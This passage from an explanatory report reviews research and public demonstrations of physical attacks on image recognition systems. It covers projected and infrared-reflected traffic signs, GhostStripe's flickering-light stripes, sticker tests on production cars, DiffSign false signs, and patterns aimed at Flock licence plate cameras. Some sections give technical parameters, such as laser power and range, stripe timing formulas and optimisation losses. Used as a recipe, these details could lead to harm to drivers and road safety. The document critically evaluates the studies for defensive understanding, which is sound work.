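- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The depth network sees how parts of the scene shift between frames as the car moves, which gives a rough idea of their distance.

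A fifth network combines their outputs. Keeping the networks separate stops the system from relying entirely on the easiest clue, which is usually brightness. An attacker who projects onto a smooth white wall may get past the surface network, but the projected sign can still be too bright or in an implausible place.

*Phantom Menace* reports that an early version of the check, with three networks, caught 97.6% of phantoms but rejected 2% of real signs. Discarding one real sign in fifty would be unacceptable in a car. With four networks and a stricter threshold, the paper reports that the check caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6% at that setting. Across seven research sign detectors, the check cut the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to below 1%.

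The test was too small to show that the error rate on real signs is zero. It used 5,108 images, real and projected together. Even if all of them had shown real signs, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about one in 1,700, and a lower rate could still matter because cars pass a great many signs. The real examples came from city streets at night and the phantoms from nine projection surfaces, so the results do not show how well the check would work in daylight or against a sign on a bright screen. The group ran the check on recorded images, not inside a Tesla or a Mobileye device.

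### Infrared light on a real sign

Drivers can see projected signs if they look at the right moment. An attacker can avoid this by using infrared light, which people can't see. Most commercial cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but some cars use cameras without one to improve their view at night.

In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at a real sign. The light is invisible to drivers, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a purple or magenta patch. To find the most effective size, brightness and position for the patch, the researchers repeatedly queried a recognition model and compared its confidence scores. The patch covered 7% to 17% of the sign in outdoor tests, and a 26-milliwatt laser worked from up to 25 metres away. Because the light reflects off the sign, the attacker does not have to keep the beam on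 a moving car's camera lens, which some earlier light attacks required.

The researchers photographed the signs with four infrared-sensitive cameras and tested both one-step and two-step sign readers on the pictures. The attack's success rate was 100% indoors with a stationary camera and at least 80.5% outdoors from a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h. The researchers tested cameras and recognition models, but did not measure what a finished car displays or does. They note that production cars use both types of sign reader, and cite earlier work that found the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack infrared filters. The attack is therefore plausible against some products, provided the attacker can query a sufficiently similar model.

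The team also proposed a detector for the reflections, which found 96% of attacks but raised a false alarm on 6.7% of clean signs, or about one in fifteen.

Infrared attacks have since become more flexible. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success rates above 90% at almost all the camera positions tested, and also describes tests driving past an altered sign at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a fast-spinning infrared display that an attacker can switch on or change at will to mislead sign classifiers.

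### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Visible light can also carry a pattern that people can't see, if it flickers fast enough. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If the lamp lighting a sign changes colour during the exposure, the picture shows coloured stripes, while a person sees a steadily lit sign.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, built an attack called GhostStripe on this effect. Their camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds, so a red flash of 3 milliseconds tints about 100 rows. To place stripes on the sign, the attacker has to know how many rows the sign occupies:

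rows = focal length × (sign height ÷ distance) × (rows on the sensor ÷ sensor height)

The camera has a focal length of 12 mm and a sensor 3.26 mm high with 1,088 rows of pixels. A sign 75 cm tall therefore fills about 150 rows at 20 metres and 300 rows at 10 metres. The stripes have to stretch as the car approaches, or the classifier will receive a different part of the pattern in each frame. GhostStripe measures the car's distance with a laser rangefinder at the roadside and adjusts the flicker to match. It also has to repeat the flicker at exactly the camera's frame rate, or the stripes will roll up or down the picture.

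With the simpler version, GhostStripe1, the attacker cannot control where on the sign the stripes begin, and so cannot choose which wrong label the system gives the sign. GhostStripe2 allows both, but it needs a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable to detect the start of each frame. The researchers suggest that a dishonest garage could install the sensor.

The camera was a commercial product, the default main camera in the Chinese company Baidu's published hardware design for its Apollo self-driving platform. The team mounted it in a car and drove past a stop sign at about 10 km/h in daylight. But they put together the sign reader themselves, combining the YOLO detector with a classifier they had trained on the German sign collection used in many earlier experiments. The attack fooled only the classifier, and the detector still found the sign.

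| Version | Attacker's knowledge of the classifier | Frames with any wrong label, average | Frames with the chosen label ("priority road"), average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe1 | White-box | 81.5% | – |
| GhostStripe1 | Black-box | 73.4% | – |
| GhostStripe2 | White-box | – | 83.2% |
| GhostStripe2 | Black-box | – | 82.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, a stable wrong label in up to 94% of frames, but that was GhostStripe1's best run. On average, its most common wrong label appeared in only about half the frames, so a car that checks several frames for agreement might detect the changes. Randomly placed stripes had almost no effect, which shows that the design of the pattern mattered.

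The black-box attacker still needs a working copy of the classifier to query, which is hard to get for a closed car system. The attack also depends on a short exposure. At 1/250 of a second, the camera starts about 133 rows in the time each row collects light. Those rows cover nearly the whole height of the sign at 20 metres, so the stripes blur together. In laboratory tests at that exposure, the targeted attack failed at every distance. The attack worked at exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second, which Guo and colleagues argue car cameras usually need to avoid motion blur. Strong sunlight weakened the attack, and it can follow only one car at a time.

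The researchers did not connect the classifier to driving software, because the public systems they knew of responded to traffic lights but not to signs. A camera that exposes all its rows at once would remove the stripes but cost the carmaker more. A second camera with different optics might also reveal the attack, unless the car gives priority to the targeted camera.

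## The same attacks tried on several car models

Earlier experiments on production cars tested each attack on one model, or at most a few from one maker. To find out whether any published sign attack works across the market, Wang and colleagues tried three attacks on four cars from four brands. They presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. Nearly all the attacks failed, and the few that worked did so every time, on a single car.

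### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

The cars were from model years 2023 and 2024, and all four brands were among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. The team altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The 25 mph signs are usually in residential areas or near schools, where children may be crossing.

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, because the function is useless if the car misses the sign. They looked for printed attacks that had already transferred between research models, since these seemed most likely to work on a closed product. Three attacks qualified: the version of RP2 that Eykholt's group rebuilt for detectors in 2018; SIB, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues published in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019); and the 2022 attack by Jia's team. Wang and colleagues prepared each on two surrogates, the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

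The tests took place on the roof of a car park. The project page, *commercial tsr test*, specifies sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, with a light meter reading between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. A driver passed each altered sign three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign correctly. This was a system-level test of the sign reader and did not show whether a car would have braked or changed speed.

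Three methods and two surrogates give six patterns for each sign, so the thirty combinations in the results correspond to five sign functions across the four cars. This is presumably because most of the cars displayed only one of the two signs.

The attack failed on every pass in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on every pass in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

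Those two figures measure different things. The 51.6% comes from frames in which research detectors missed the sign, and the 6.67% comes from passes in which a production car failed to display it. An attack that fools the detector in half the frames could succeed on every pass or on none, depending on how the car combines detections across frames.

The 6.67% also doesn't match the result for any of the four cars. No attack worked on three of them, but two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time on the fourth. The original paper had reported a transfer rate for one of those two patterns of below 20% on research models. The fourth car's stop-sign reader was therefore easier to fool than the research models used to stand in for it, even though the car came from one of the country's leading brands.

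An attacker could do better than the average by testing first, as Morgulis and colleagues did when they filtered their signs before printing. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well published methods work in general, so their figure is a poor guide to how well an attacker would do after renting the right car and keeping only the patterns that fool it.

### A stop sign stored for a minute

Because the success rate was low, the team looked for something in the cars that the research models lacked. They showed a car a stop sign for one to three seconds, then hid it. The car was still displaying the sign 60 seconds later, according to Wang and colleagues' conference slides. An ordinary tracker typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, so tracking does not explain this.

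The car stores the sign's type and location until the sign no longer matters, for instance because the car has driven past it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car clears the sign based on location rather than time. The design makes sense in a queue at a junction, where a lorry may block the camera's view of the stop sign for a minute or more.

When a car stores the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. Storage also helps someone trying to create a false sign, who needs to fool the car only once.

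The slides illustrate this with an attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, so its average success rate is 50%. At the system level, a hiding attack with this average succeeds 0% of the time, because the car stored the sign before the attack began to work, while an appearing attack succeeds 100% of the time, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

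### From single frames to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. Let *t* be the shortest time the car needs to store a sign, *v* its speed and *d* the length of the approach. The car covers a distance of *v* × *t* while storing a sign, so the approach contains

m = d ÷ (v × t)

stretches in which it could do so. With made-up numbers, a car that needs half a second and travels at 25 mph (about 11.2 metres per second) covers 5.6 metres in that time. An approach of 28 metres then has five stretches.

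In the simplest case, the attack has the same chance *x* of working in each stretch, and the stretches are independent. A hiding attack has to work in all of them, so the chances multiply:

hiding success = xᵐ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. The chance of that is (1 − x)ᵐ, which leaves

appearing success = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack fools the detector half the time (x = 0.5) and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of approaches, and making a false one appear succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%.

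Real success rates change with distance, so the general version multiplies a separate rate for each stretch:

hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The first result can never exceed the smallest rate, because multiplying by a number below 1 makes a product smaller. By the same argument, the second can never fall below the largest rate. If hiding and creating a sign have the same success rate in each stretch, hiding one is therefore at least as hard as creating one.

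For published hiding attacks at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, the formulas reduced one success rate from 56.8% to 6.6% and another from 87.1% to 45.1%. They also change which refinements are worth making, because some that had raised success by more than 20 percentage points under the old measure added only about 1 point at system level. Under the simple formula with five stretches, for example, raising *x* from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach from almost zero to only 1%.

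These results depend on two assumptions that may not hold on a road. One is that the outcome in each stretch is independent of the others. A pattern whose colours look wrong in afternoon light may fail in every stretch, but work in all of them under cloud. If the outcomes were completely linked, an attack with x = 0.5 would hide the sign on half of all approaches instead of 3.1%.

The formulas also assume that each stretch is a single success or failure, but a camera takes many pictures in half a second. If the car stores a sign only after detecting it in many frames in a row, an attack that fools every second frame could keep the sign from ever being stored. Hiding a sign would then be much easier than the formulas predict, and creating a false one much harder. Some cars probably do wait for several frames, since the Tesla in the Ben-Gurion experiments did not reliably detect the briefest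 phantom signs.

### Other reasons why the attacks may have failed

Some evidence supports memory as the explanation. Wang and colleagues applied their formula to attacks transferred between research models and got a success rate of about 13% for hiding attacks. That is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars than to the 51.6% in the original papers.

The results for individual cars give some reason to doubt that memory is the main protection. One of the four cars showed no memory lasting 20 seconds or more, yet every attack on it failed. The car whose stop-sign reader was fooled had such memory. Two cars are too few to show that memory doesn't help, but something else must have stopped the attacks on the car without it.

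The most likely explanation is that the patterns did not transfer to that car's detector. Transfer can fail badly even between research models. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) took false stop signs made with SIB on the detector YOLO v3 and inserted them into ordinary photographs in 1,000 different ways. YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but seven other detectors did so in only 0.5% to 20.4%. The detectors judged single pictures, so tracking and memory did not affect these figures. SIB's false signs differ from its hiding stickers, but the same weakness could easily explain many of the failures on the car-park roof.

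The low speed may also have contributed. A car takes five times as long to cover the same approach at 5 mph as at 25 mph, so it has five times as many chances to store the sign. In the made-up example, five stretches become 25. The table applies the simple formula to both cases.

| Chance of hiding the sign in one stretch | Whole approach at 25 mph (5 stretches) | Whole approach at 5 mph (25 stretches) |
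|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 7.2% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 77.8% |

By this calculation, an attack that would hide a sign on most approaches at 25 mph could fail on nearly all of them at 5 mph. If the formula is right, the tests may have underestimated the danger for cars that have the memory. Driving slowly past printed signs is understandable on a car park roof, but the results are a poor guide to how the attacks would work on a residential street, and a worse one for faster roads.

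Three passes per combination is also a small sample. Three successes in a row rule out only success rates below about 37%, and three failures rule out only rates above about 63%. For any one car and pattern, the attack could therefore still work on half of all passes.

The failures are stronger evidence together than individually. None of the 84 passes across the 28 combinations succeeded, which would be extremely unlikely if most of the attacks worked half the time. If all the combinations had the same success rate, it would have to be below about 3.5%. But there is no reason to expect the same rate across different cars, signs and methods, and a few of the 28 could still be moderately effective.

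### A second try at the 2022 attack

Jia's team had reported that its altered 40 km/h signs stopped a 2021 car from displaying the limit. Wang and colleagues used the four newer cars to test whether that success was typical. Their version of the attack fooled the research detector almost exactly as often as the original had, but every attack on a speed limit sign, including this one, failed on the cars.

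The later tests used different signs and cars from the original. The 2021 car was tested on a 40 km/h sign, which has a red ring around the number, and the later cars on a US 25 mph sign, which is a white rectangle with black lettering. Since Jia's team had not named its car, nobody could test the same model again. The failure shows that the attack does not work on speed limit signs in general, but not that the original result was wrong.

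The original result was already weak evidence because each attack was tested in only one pass. If the car's sign reader sometimes missed unaltered signs, it might have missed the altered sign even without the pattern.

The rebuilt attack may also have been less effective than the original in some way that tests on the research detector did not reveal. Two patterns can fool the same detector equally often but differ considerably in how well they transfer to other detectors. Ma, Ningfei Wang and their co-authors later tried to reproduce the appearing attack from the same 2022 paper. They decided that a fair comparison was impossible because the paper left out details of the simulated views and other settings. Similar gaps may have affected the rebuilt hiding attack, even though its results on the research model closely matched the original's. Released code or a spare copy of the printed sign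 would have settled the question.

### A third of the market, by one count

Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests can represent at least 33.2% of the commercial sign readers sold in the United States in 2023.

Tesla sold 498,000 cars in the United States that year, out of about 13.0 million sold by the fifteen leading brands. Its share was 3.8%, which the researchers use as the upper limit for the earlier test on a single Tesla model. Their estimate therefore counts every car a brand sold as though it had the sign reader they tested.

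This is far too generous. A brand sells many models, which may have different cameras, suppliers and software, or no sign reader at all. Even a single model can change within a few years, as McAfee found when it compared the 2016 Teslas with newer ones. The 33.2% also combines the sales of five brands, although the team tested cars from only four. The figure is therefore more likely to be an upper limit than the minimum implied by "at least". The sample is still much broader than any before it, but it is more accurate to describe it as four cars than as a third of the market.

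The team tested four car models but listed five on its project page, where it explained that one was a decoy. This protects the manufacturers by preventing readers from identifying the tested cars with certainty. The team informed the manufacturers of its results and agreed to keep the affected one anonymous. In pictures of the tests, it covered the vehicles or showed a model that was not among the four.

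Anonymity may have made it easier to report a weakness that no software update had yet removed, since an attacker doesn't know which car to target. But owners and other researchers can't tell which model is affected or whether a later update has helped, which was also a problem with the unnamed car in the Negev tests. Anonymity protects the manufacturer while it lasts, but drivers benefit only if the manufacturer uses that time to fix the fault.

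### The university's announcement

UC Irvine (2025) announced in March that its researchers had shown "for the first time" that multicoloured stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. The announcement claimed much more than the paper supports, because the cars had driver assistance systems and were not self-driving, and every attack on a speed limit sign failed. Earlier teams had already fooled production cars with altered signs, so the new part was testing the same attacks on several models.

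The announcement also describes attacks that make "nonexistent signs appear out of nowhere" for some vehicles. The team discusses such attacks in the paper and calculates how well they should work, but tried only hiding attacks on the four cars. Ningfei Wang, who led the research, is quoted as saying that spatial memorization makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The memory experiment partly supports him, because a car that had detected a stop sign for a second kept displaying it for a minute. But that sign was real, so the experiment did not show that the car would mistake an adversarial poster for a stop sign.

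UC Irvine adds that these attacks can cause emergency braking, speeding and other violations, but the tests recorded only what the cars displayed. Qi Alfred Chen, another member of the team, cites Waymo's robotaxi service, with more than 150,000 rides a week, to explain why the subject matters, though the experiments didn't test any robotaxis.

The announcement reports that cheap stickers can defeat sign readers in top-selling brands. Its most important omission is that 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The paper gives that result in its introduction and treats it as something that needs explaining.

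### False signs made with an image generator

The four-car tests did not include appearing attacks, but tests of these followed in November 2025. Ma and colleagues designed false signs with a text-to-image generator and drove two production cars past them. Their method, DiffSign, is meant to produce images that people see as graffiti or advertising but a car recognises as a particular traffic sign.

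An image generator of this type begins with random noise and removes it step by step until the result fits a written description. The attacker describes a traffic sign but replaces the part that people rely on most. For a stop sign, the description might ask for a red octagon with a ghost painted on it instead of the word "STOP". A program then adjusts the noise from which the generator starts, so as to reduce the sum

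L = Lₛ + λ × L_d

The first term, Lₛ, falls as the picture comes closer to the attacker's description, as judged by CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. The second, L_d, falls as a surrogate detector, YOLO v5, becomes more confident that the picture shows the sign the attacker wants. The weight λ balances the two. Without Lₛ, the attack still fooled the detector, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture. Without L_d, success rates were below 1%.

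The generator could not imitate Chinese speed limit signs from a description alone, and only 14.6% of the simulated attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues instead started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and had the generator replace the number, for example with a robot, which raised the success rate to 82.5%.

For the car tests, the team printed its false signs as posters 60 cm square and placed them either straight ahead or to one side. It tested one car with a false 5 km/h limit and the other with a false "Children Crossing" sign. Each car passed the poster ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, while someone on the back seat watched the displays. After every pass, the driver took the car away from the site until its memory was clear, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. Otherwise a single success could have carried over into the next pass and been counted twice.

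The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of the passes. Each scenario had ten passes instead of three, which makes this firmer evidence than most earlier car tests provide. It is also the best evidence so far that an appearing attack prepared on a research model can work reliably on more than one production car. The 2024 attack by Sato's team, which also used an image generator, was tried only once.

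The formulas predict this contrast with the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the contrast doesn't confirm them, because the two experiments used different cars, signs and methods. DiffSign also transferred far better than its predecessors on research models that have no memory. In the simulation where the SIB patterns failed on most of the eight detectors, DiffSign's false stop signs had an average success rate of 82.7% across all eight. A cleaner test would use one method to make both a hiding and an appearing attack and try them on the same car.

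At night, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign fooled the surrogate in only 47.8% of video frames, but they argue that spatial memorization could raise this to 100% for a complete sign reader. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent stretches is about 96%, so the claim is plausible in theory. However, the cars were tested only in sunshine, and one of them could not recognise stop signs at all.

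How far these posters count as adversarial examples depends on what people see in them. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the kind it imitated, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, so most people disagreed with the detectors. But the posters keep much of a sign's shape and colour, and some started as a picture of the real sign. A car that accepts a red octagon without lettering as a stop sign has a fairly simple weakness, which an attacker might also exploit with a hand-painted sign. The paper describes no test drives past a plain, hand-made imitation, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern contributed on the road.

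In a second survey question, about stealth, only 41% of participants thought a DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life, though just 12% thought so for SIB. Even an odd picture may pass for an advertisement on a billboard or the back of a van.

The same paper reports that DiffSign caused unnecessary stops in all ten runs of a driving simulation, whereas older attacks caused none. The older attacks fooled the detector only from about 15 metres away, too late to affect the simulated car, while DiffSign worked from up to 30 metres. On the real cars, the team checked only the display. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could be dangerous if the car obeyed it, but neither the tests nor the simulation covered that case.

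Like the four-car study, this one doesn't name the brands of its cars because of responsible disclosure. It also isn't an independent check on that study, since Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign may not represent other models, and that they don't yet understand why their patterns transfer so well.

### New stickers on old research models

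Much of the research on altered signs still doesn't test them on a car. For its physical test, *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) ran research models on photographs of altered signs, taken from several distances and angles. The signs were printed on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a position where the same black or white rectangle would make a classifier misread any sign. They edited the stickers into Street View pictures of three signs (stop, yield and merge), because altering real signs could be illegal or dangerous. They tested only LISA-CNN, the small classifier design that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked in 2017. It often classified the altered signs as pedestrian crossing signs. The most effective single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size, so part of the effect may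 come from covering the sign.

Etim and Szefer say they used only one model because it is the most common in this research, and that "the ideas should apply equally to other models". *PaniCar* (2025), a paper on how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver assistance, quotes a more cautious survey, which says that "AI component-level errors do not necessarily lead to system-level effects". The four-car tests give reason to doubt even that an attack on one model will work on another. All three attacks that Wang and colleagues chose had already transferred between research models, but on three of the four cars none of them worked.

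## Public demonstrations against licence plate readers and surveillance cameras

Designers, hobbyists and security professionals have carried out most of the public attacks on licence plate readers, at conferences or in online videos. They seldom report how often an attack worked and how often it failed, so their evidence is weaker than that of the research groups that tested cars. Most of them want people to be able to avoid the cameras, whereas the car researchers hoped manufacturers would fix the flaws.

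A licence plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, finds the plate and converts its characters to text. It stores the text with the time and place, and often the car's make and details such as bumper stickers. An attacker can fill the database with plates that are not on any car, or keep a real car or plate out of it. The recent demonstrations mainly targeted Flock Safety, an American company that has sold more than 120,000 cameras to about 6,000 police departments, according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026).

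### Number plates on a T-shirt

At the 2019 DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, the designer Kate Rose presented clothes meant to put false plates into the database. The Irish Times describes a T-shirt printed in bold yellow letters with the words of the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects people from unreasonable searches. A plate reader registers the text as a collection of number plates. Rose got the idea when a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told her that plate readers recorded picket fences as plates.

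This is an appearing attack. Like the projected stop signs, it needs no computed pattern, because the software reads the characters correctly and its only mistake is to treat them as a car's plate. The artist Adam Harvey had worked on a similar idea for faces in 2016, using a fabric with a pattern that software would detect as eyes and mouths.

Rose's claim is plausible, since a plate reader that records a fence as a plate may well do the same with printed letters. The Irish Times doesn't name any reader she tested or give a success rate. The shirt might also fail against software that uses tail lights or a rear window to find the plate.

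Even if the shirts work, a few of them would hardly affect the database. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, quotes Flock's figure of more than 20 billion scans a month. If a thousand people wore such shirts and the cameras recorded a hundred false plates a day from each, that would add 3 million false entries a month, or about 0.015% of the total. The false entries would not hide any real car either, because an officer searching for one plate would not see the others.

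Rose's argument about reliability is stronger. She said that "things of great importance" should not depend on a system that fabric can fool. She compared her work to disclosing a flaw in a phone and called on people who consider plate readers essential to find better ways to verify the data the readers record.

### A clear sticker that hides a plate from software

In a 2025 video, the musician and engineer Benn Jordan put a transparent sticker with small dark marks on a real number plate to stop software from reading it. Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) reports that, depending on the pattern, the software read a wrong number or missed the plate altogether, although people could still read it.

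According to Coconote's transcript of the video, Jordan tested printed stickers at 12 mph and at slower, car-park speeds, using a camera and computer he had put together himself. He tried them against four recognition systems: Rekor, Plate Recognizer, OpenALPR and a version of YOLO. One sticker lowered the software's confidence so much that it registered no plate. Jordan said that not all the patterns passed the test but "a lot of them did".

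Rekor is a company similar to Flock, so the list of targets went beyond research models. But Jordan showed live results from only some of the systems, gave no success rates for the driving tests, and didn't test a Flock camera. The title of DeFlockILM's campaign page, *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI*, therefore overstates what the experiment showed.

The driving tests also provide little evidence of how the sticker would work at night. Jordan says that many police readers have a separate infrared camera for the dark, with a flash that makes the plate stand out against a nearly black picture. He modelled his own reader on the daytime camera, and printed marks can look quite different in infrared.

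If the software misses a plate, it has no number to store, but if it misreads one, it may record a number that belongs to someone else, whose car then appears in the database at a place it never visited.

Even a perfect sticker would leave the rest of the car identifiable. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, discusses a 2024 presentation in which Flock advertised a "Vehicle Fingerprint" that lets officers search by decals, bumper stickers and roof racks when they don't have a full plate number.

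### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, targets an earlier step with his project noRecognition, which generates patterns meant to stop software from recognising a car or person at all. He spent about a year on it at home in Kansas City. According to TechSpot, his system ran about 31 million tests of patterns against detection software, adjusting those that failed. The tests were digital and did not involve driving past a camera.

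The first public test took place at DEF CON on 7 August 2026. Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in patterned vinyl and drove it past a Flock camera. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) reports that the detection software logged nothing, and that the patterns cover a car's body but not its number plate. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," but said the wheels had been a challenge.

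"Proved" is too strong a word for one reported pass. As with the single-pass tests on cars, one success rules out only very low success rates, and Carscoops itself called the demonstration "still a single test".

Swearingen also had a financial interest in a good result, because he launched a crowdfunding campaign for clothing with his patterns in the same week. The campaign had a goal of $5,000 and raised more than $40,000, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He says the money will pay for fabric, cameras and computing. He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them, but this secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking how well those patterns work.

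Swearingen says that he has beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tested, some of which are in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. These tests don't establish that the patterns can fool the three companies' products, although Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concludes that they can. A finished product may use a retrained version of an open-source detector and add further checks. Such differences can matter a lot, since some attacks that transferred between research models failed on production cars.

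Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several others, and that he was still looking for one that works on many. This suggests that he used different patterns to beat the 11 detectors. A car can display only one pattern at a time, but it may pass several kinds of camera on the same journey.

### What Donut Media's video added

Donut Media's video appeared around the start of September, and it makes the August claim look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages:

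| Covering on the Yaris | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Detected as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence |
| Patterned wrap on the body | Still detected, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Patterned wrap on the body and windows | The camera did not trigger |

Swearingen said the camera takes and saves a photograph only if its confidence that it has detected a car is at least 75%. The wrap therefore had to lower the confidence by more than 15 percentage points, and did so only after the team blocked the driver's view through the windows. The August reports did not mention the windows, and Carscoops does not make clear whether the video shows the DEF CON pass or a separate session.

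The run with the bare car is a useful control because it shows that the camera could detect this Yaris. The article mentions no run with plain vinyl over the body and windows. Detectors may rely partly on windows to recognise a car, so covering them could lower a detector's confidence whatever the pattern. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the computed design contributed.

It is also unclear what the camera kept. The August reports say it recorded the car, but according to Swearingen it would not have saved a photograph below the 75% threshold. Any stored footage could still be used to track the car, because a person could find the car in it or the operator could later search it with better software.

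The wrap also makes the car much easier for people to spot. Carscoops wrote that the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a million cars and called the result a "wildly impractical proof of concept".

None of these reports includes an independent repeat of the test or a comment from Flock on the wrap. Mother Jones reports that earlier in August journalists had received an automatic reply saying that Flock's media team was "touching grass and taking a break".

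### Privacy and the case for reliable identification

Jordan objects to a searchable history of everyone's movements that police can consult without a warrant, but not to police officers reading his plate or to readers mounted on police cars. He cites *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision that requires a warrant for prolonged tracking of a phone's location, but acknowledges that the court has not ruled on plate readers. Swearingen says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants.

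Mother Jones reports that dozens of police officers have lost their jobs or faced criminal charges for allegedly using Flock's system to stalk people. The magazine also cites the campaign group DeFlock, which counted at least 56 municipalities that had cancelled contracts, switched off cameras or turned Flock down since the start of 2026. Many of these towns moved to a competitor.

Police leaders reply that the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) also mentions a preliminary study suggesting that they can deter car theft. Flock has claimed that its technology was instrumental in solving 10% of reported crime in the United States. Critics and some of the company's own researchers dispute this figure, according to BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras*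 (2026).

Flock has responded to the stalking cases by claiming that it is better at catching abusers. In posts quoted by Mother Jones, Flock's head of strategy, Rahul Sidhu, claimed that no competitor audits the use of its system as thoroughly on such a scale. He compared taking away an officer's access to the database to taking away their gun. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Flock should not expect praise for monitoring a problem it had created.

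Sidhu may be right that auditing reveals more cases, but an audit finds misuse after it has happened, and most of Flock's new safeguards are optional for police departments. A pattern that hides a protester's car would also hide a stalker's or a thief's equally well, and the demonstrators cannot limit who uses it.

### Laws against altered plates

The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) raised obscuring a number plate from a traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanour, which can bring up to 60 days in jail, according to the City of Weston. The act also made it an offence to buy, possess, make or sell a "license plate obscuring device". The state Senate passed it by 36 votes to 0 (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 253*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 October 2025.

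Florida's law against obscuring licence plates covers more than whether people can read them. *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, quotes the section on plates. The section covers material put "onto or around" a plate that affects its legibility or detectability, and anything that "interferes with the ability to record any feature or detail on the license plate".

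Carscoops concluded that Jordan's sticker could send a driver to jail in Florida. The term "detectability" seems to cover software failing to read a plate, though a defendant might argue that the camera still records the plate because every character is clear in its pictures. Anyone who fits a sticker designed to defeat plate readers could hardly claim to have done so unknowingly.

A state memo of 12 December 2025 supports the same interpretation. According to Cabrera's *State memo clarifies new law on license plate frames*, it allows ordinary frames but describes the law's purpose as banning devices that interfere with recording the plate number or validation sticker. However, the memo is guidance to police, and a court could interpret the wording differently.

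It is less clear whether the law applies to Swearingen's wrap, which leaves the plate uncovered. A prosecutor could argue that vinyl on the bumper is material "around" the plate that prevents the camera from recording it, but this stretches the wording. Cluley thinks it is an open question whether such a wrap might become an offence. Rose's T-shirt seems to fall outside these rules because it puts nothing on or around a plate.

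DeFlockILM, which campaigns to remove Flock's cameras from the Wilmington area of North Carolina, advises against using the sticker. It warns that doing so is almost certainly illegal in the state because plates must be legible and unobstructed, and that a modified plate would only draw attention to the car. Jordan also told his viewers not to put his test stickers on a car and drive it on public roads.

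Police may still spot drivers who try to defeat the cameras. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* describes a driver in Queens, New York, who spent $56 on two ordinary reflective anti-camera stickers and got a ticket when police noticed the film on his plate.

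## Misreadings and attacks observed outside tests

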